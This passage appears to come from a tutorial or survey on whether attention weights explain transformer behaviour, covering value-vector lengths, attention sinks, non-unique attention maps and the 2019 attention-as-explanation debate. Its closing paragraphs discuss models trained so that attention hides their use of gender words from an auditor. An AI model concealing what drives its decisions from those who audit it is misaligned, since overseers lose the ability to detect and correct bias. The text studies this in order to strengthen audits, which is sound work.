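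*Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) measured these lengths in BERT's 144 heads. Lengths typically differed from their head's average by only about 22%, so this variation can't explain very low weights in most heads. But in the head with the most variation, the longest vector was 13 times as long as the shortest.

Multiplying each attention weight by the length of the vector it scales exposes this cause, but length doesn't fully measure a position's influence. Two long vectors can cancel each other out, and later layers may not use some directions. If the attention step is in the last layer, the experimenter can also calculate how much each position's vector raises the score of the correct token.

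### Several heads that share the work

Several heads can together identify the source token even if none of them does so alone. Suppose a string contains each of the vocabulary's 16 tokens once, and a layer has eight heads. Each head gives the source a weight of 0.2 and gives the other 0.8 to one wrong position, which is different for each head. If each head adds 10 times a position's weight to the output score of the token there, the source token scores 16 in total and the eight wrong tokens score 8 each.

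| Heads removed | Score of the right token | Highest score of a wrong token | Probability of the right token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 16 | 8 | 99.7% |
| 1 | 14 | 8 | 98.3% |
| 2 | 12 | 8 | 90% |
| 3 | 10 | 8 | 60% |
| 4 | 8 | 8 | 20% |

Each of the eight heads puts its largest attention weight on the wrong token, and removing any single head has little effect. The source token has the largest weight only when we add the eight attention maps together. To test whether the output depends on the source edge, we have to block that edge in all eight heads at once.

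Different layers can also attend to different source words. Kobayashi and colleagues give an example from a German-to-English translation model that has just written "a" and is about to write "student". The decoder's earlier layers attend mostly to "ein", the source of "a", and the later layers attend to "Schüler", the source of "student". An average over all layers would put much of the weight on "ein", which is the wrong source for the next word.

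A 2026 blog post, *Attention Weight Is Not Information Flow*, describes a more extreme case. A small transformer had to read the bit stored at a given address in a list. Flipping that bit changed the output about 99.5% of the time, compared with 0.5% for any other bit. With a short list, the attention map clearly showed the lookup. With a longer one, the final query barely concentrated its attention on the right cell for most addresses, but patching showed the bit's value moving towards the output position layer by layer. The author guessed twice how the heads and layers shared the work, and both guesses turned out to be wrong. This is one informal experiment, but it's a good reason to test such explanations before accepting them.

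### Large weights that contribute almost nothing

Attention weights have to sum to 1, so a head with nothing useful to fetch still has to put its weight somewhere. Many heads put it on an attention sink, a position that gets a large weight but often has a very short value vector. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) explains why this comes close to doing nothing:

length of the output ≤ w₁‖v₁‖ + w₂‖v₂‖ + … + wₙ‖vₙ‖

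where ‖v‖ is the length of v. If a sink has a weight of 0.9 and a vector of length 0.01, it contributes at most 0.009. If the other 0.1 goes to a source token whose vector has length 1, that token contributes 0.1. The attention mass is only 0.1, but the source accounts for 92% of the two contributions.

In BERT, the separator between two passages often acts as an attention sink. Kobayashi and colleagues found a rank correlation of −0.69 between its attention weight and the length of its vector, so heads that gave it more weight tended to have a shorter vector for it. For ordinary words, the correlation was only −0.06.

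Sinks usually form at the first position. *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) reports that language models develop one there within two layers, even without a start token. In a copying task, the first input token is then both a likely sink and the source of the first output. A head that always gives this token a weight of 0.8 would seem to find the first source and miss all the others. Putting a start marker before the string avoids this confusion because the marker is never a source.

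Repeated tokens can also attract attention. According to *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (2025), they get about as much attention in the middle layers as the first token of an ordinary sentence. Strings in which one symbol makes up 95% of the tokens may therefore contain several sinks. The paper links the attention to both repeated and first tokens to hidden states with unusually large norms. A hidden state with a large norm can still produce a value vector with a small one, so the experimenter should measure the norm after applying the value and output matrices.

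*BOS Summary* (2026) cites recent work arguing that an attention sink can carry information about the whole input and affect what the model writes. To test this, the experimenter can replace the sink's value vector with zeros and leave the attention weights unchanged. Blocking attention to the sink before the softmax would be a poor test because it would also increase all the other attention weights. If the sink's weight were 0.9, the others would become ten times as large.

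### Different attention maps for the same task

Even if we account for moved information, vector lengths, shared work and sinks, there may be no single correct attention map. A head whose value vectors are the single numbers 1, 2 and 3 returns 2 if all the weight is on the second position, and also if half is on the first and half on the third. *On Identifiability in Transformers* proves that attention weights aren't unique when the sequence has more tokens than the head's vectors have numbers. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) objects that the proof leaves out how the network computes the weights. Queries and keys can't produce every map, and the alternatives they allow depend on how many numbers each key contains. Non-uniqueness is rarely a problem for 32 tokens with vectors of several hundred numbers, because two different sets of weights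 would almost never give the same average.

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, make a stronger claim about whole networks. They studied nested brackets, as Sharma and colleagues did, with a limited depth. The obvious map puts the weight on the matching opening bracket. Their main theorem shows how little the task requires of the map, under these conditions:

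- The transformer has two layers, and the first layer's output at each position depends only on the bracket's type and depth.
- The second layer's normalisation rescales the attention output to a fixed length, however short it was.
- The network reaches the lowest possible squared error on strings of every length.
- Every bracket's value vector is still non-zero after the normalisation subtracts its mean.

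Under these conditions, a matching pair of brackets has to cancel out in the second layer's attention output. For example, an opening bracket with weight 0.3 and value vector v cancels with a closing bracket with weight 0.1 and value vector −3v. The proof works by repeatedly inserting matched pairs into a string, which doesn't change the correct next bracket. If the pairs left any remainder, it would grow with each insertion until it made up almost all of the rescaled output. The network would then be unable to identify the type of the last open bracket and would make mistakes.

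The pairs cancel for every query only if the difference between the scores of an opening bracket and its partner is the same for every closing bracket that acts as the query. Wen and colleagues call this the balance condition. They also prove that, conversely, scores that satisfy the condition allow a perfect solution if the first layer's vectors are linearly independent and the second layer has a large enough feed-forward network. For networks trained on strings of limited length with a nearly optimal loss, the pairs only have to cancel approximately, and the permitted remainder shrinks in proportion to 1/N, where N is the length.

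Uniform attention satisfies the balance condition because all its scores are equal. The vectors for matched brackets then cancel, leaving the sum of the vectors for the brackets still open. Each vector also encodes depth, so the feed-forward network can pick out the deepest open bracket. Wen and colleagues trained such networks, which reached over 99% accuracy with an attention map that contains no information about the string.

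Ordinary training also led to varied attention maps. In the main experiments, two-layer transformers with one head were trained on strings of fewer than 28 brackets, with two bracket types and a maximum depth of four. All of them predicted at least 97% of closing brackets correctly, but most of their maps didn't follow the obvious pattern. To measure this variation, Wen and colleagues compared the maps from 40 random starts on one string, adding up the squared differences between all the weights of two maps.

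| Maps compared | Average difference |
| --- | --- |
| Trained, with position codes | 2.20 |
| Trained, without position codes | 2.27 |
| Random maps | 2.85 |
| Trained, with the simple first layer that the theorem assumes | 0.24 |

The trained maps differed almost as much as random ones, but the measure is hard to interpret. Two rows that put all their weight in different places add 2 to the total, so an average of 2.20 could come from small differences in many rows or from complete disagreement in one. In the last row of the table, fixing the first layer was enough to make the maps similar, even though the theorem still allows many other maps.

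By contrast, the bracket transformers of Sharma and colleagues put nearly all their attention on the matching bracket. They had to handle far more bracket types and deeper nesting, which may leave fewer easy alternatives. The theorem proves that the freedom exists, but we have to measure how much of it a trained network uses on each task.

The same freedom exists in copying. If the value vectors have a separate direction for each combination of token and position, their uniform average contains the whole string in order, and a large enough feed-forward network can read out the next token. For 16 symbols and 16 positions, 256 directions are enough. A single attention step can therefore allow perfect copying with low attention mass on the source token, even if no token has moved and all the value vectors have the same length.

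Wen and colleagues also tested networks on strings of 400 to 500 brackets. Among networks with the simple first layer, those whose pairs cancelled less completely did worse. Training that encouraged cancellation improved their accuracy. The measure of cancellation combines attention weights with value vectors, and it predicted success on long strings even though the attention maps often looked uninformative.

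### The dispute of 2019

The three papers in this dispute mostly tested text classifiers, which have no gold alignment, so some of their arguments may not apply to copying, reversal and flipping.

Jain and Wallace expected attention weights that explain a model's output to agree with other measures of importance. For recurrent encoders, the average rank correlation between attention weights and gradients was only 0.08 to 0.47, depending on the dataset and class. For encoders that processed each word separately, it was 0.48 to 0.84. Jain and Wallace suspected that the recurrent encoder mixes information between words, which fits what Serrano and Smith found.

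They also expected different attention weights to lead to different predictions. To test this, they shuffled the attention weights of trained models and searched for substitutes that differed as much as possible from the originals but barely changed the prediction. In one negative film review, the original weights emphasised "waste" and the substitutes emphasised "was", but the model's score was 0.01 both times. They found such substitutes for many texts. The main exception was diagnosing diabetes from medical notes, where a few words seem to decide positive cases and changing the weights did change the prediction.

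Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that the trained models would never have produced these weights, because Jain and Wallace had chosen them freely for each text. They also argued that a second explanation doesn't make the first one false. The classifier reduces an average film review of 179 tokens to a single number, so it's no surprise that many sets of weights give the same result.

Jain and Wallace's second objection is much weaker for copying, where only one input token determines each output. If very different weights left the outputs unchanged, then either the outputs wouldn't depend on this attention step or several positions would hold the same information. Either finding would be useful, so the substitution test is more informative in copying than in classification. Jain and Wallace left sequence-to-sequence tasks to future work, and their results don't predict the test's outcome in copying.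 The diabetes exception is probably the closest case, because it also depends on a few decisive words.

Serrano and Smith removed weights instead of replacing them. In classifiers with attention over sentences, the predicted class stayed the same for 84% to 90% of the texts whether they removed the largest weight or a random one. They often needed fewer removals to change the class when they ordered the weights by gradient rather than by size. They warned that the test would be too crude for translation, where almost any change might alter the output. The gold alignment solves this problem for copying, because the experimenter knows which edge to block and which wrong output to expect after redirecting its weight.

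Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed several checks of their own. One replaced the learned attention weights with uniform ones, on the grounds that attention can't explain much if the model doesn't need it. In another, they froze the attention weights learned by an LSTM and used them in a simpler network that processes each word separately. The table gives F1 scores, which combine two kinds of classification error and have a maximum of 1.

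| Dataset | LSTM, learned weights | LSTM, uniform weights | Separate words, uniform weights | Separate words, own learned weights | Separate words, LSTM's weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.706 | 0.404 | 0.699 | 0.753 |
| Anaemia | 0.938 | 0.899 | 0.873 | 0.920 | 0.931 |
| Film reviews | 0.902 | 0.879 | 0.863 | 0.888 | 0.905 |
| Single sentences from reviews | 0.831 | 0.822 | 0.812 | 0.817 | 0.824 |

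The LSTM's weights helped the simpler network on all four datasets, so they can't have been arbitrary. The gain over uniform weights was large on the diabetes dataset but only 0.012 on the single-sentence dataset, which is small enough that it could be noise. Uniform weights did almost as well as learned ones on two other datasets, both of news texts, which Wiegreffe and Pinter dropped from the later tests.

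Both checks work for copying. According to the uniform test, recurrent networks need learned attention only for their last few per cent of accuracy on some of these tasks. The frozen-weight test can also detect whether information has moved to a neighbouring state. If the attention map points to the source tokens themselves, a simpler network that processes each token separately can use it to copy. If the original network fetched each token from a neighbouring state, the map would mostly supply the wrong tokens, and the simpler network should copy badly.

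Wiegreffe and Pinter also trained eight models with different random seeds to see how much attention varies without interference. For texts without a diabetes diagnosis, the maps already differed so much between seeds that Jain and Wallace's substitute maps looked less remarkable. With a gold alignment, the experimenter can see whether such differences matter, by checking whether only one map puts most of its weight on the source token or both do and differ only in how they spread the rest.

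*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) suggests explaining models with saliency methods instead of attention, because saliency methods trace an output directly back to the input tokens. This is sensible advice for anyone who only wants to know which tokens mattered. But in copying we already know which token matters, and a good saliency method would point to it whether its information reached the output through attention or through the decoder's memory.

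### From low attention to an unused token

Pruthi and colleagues found that models trained to keep attention off the source token still solved these tasks almost as well. One such model refutes the rule that a token with low attention is unused. Because the strings are random, the model could not have found the same evidence in other tokens, as it might have in ordinary text.

The finding doesn't show where attention goes when nobody steers it. Recurrent networks with ordinary training put nearly all their attention on the source token. This remains good evidence of what such training tends to produce, but the tendency may not extend to other networks. In *On the Interpretability of Attention Networks*, Pandey and Vashisht (2022) studied classification tasks in which only one small segment of the input matters. They found that ordinary training can produce accurate models whose attention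 misses that segment, and that methods that encourage the model to focus on fewer positions helped.

The strength of low attention as evidence depends on where a model came from, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 50% chance that a hiring model uses gender words. Among ordinarily trained models, 5% of those that use these words give them low attention, compared with 90% of those that don't. If the auditor finds low attention, the probability that the model uses the words falls to about 5%. But if the developer may have trained the model to hide its use of the words, the 5% rate of low attention among models that use them no longer applies. In the worst case, all such models give the words low attention, and the probability is 53%, so the auditor has learned almost nothing. A more direct test is to swap the gender words in the input and see whether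 the model's decisions change.
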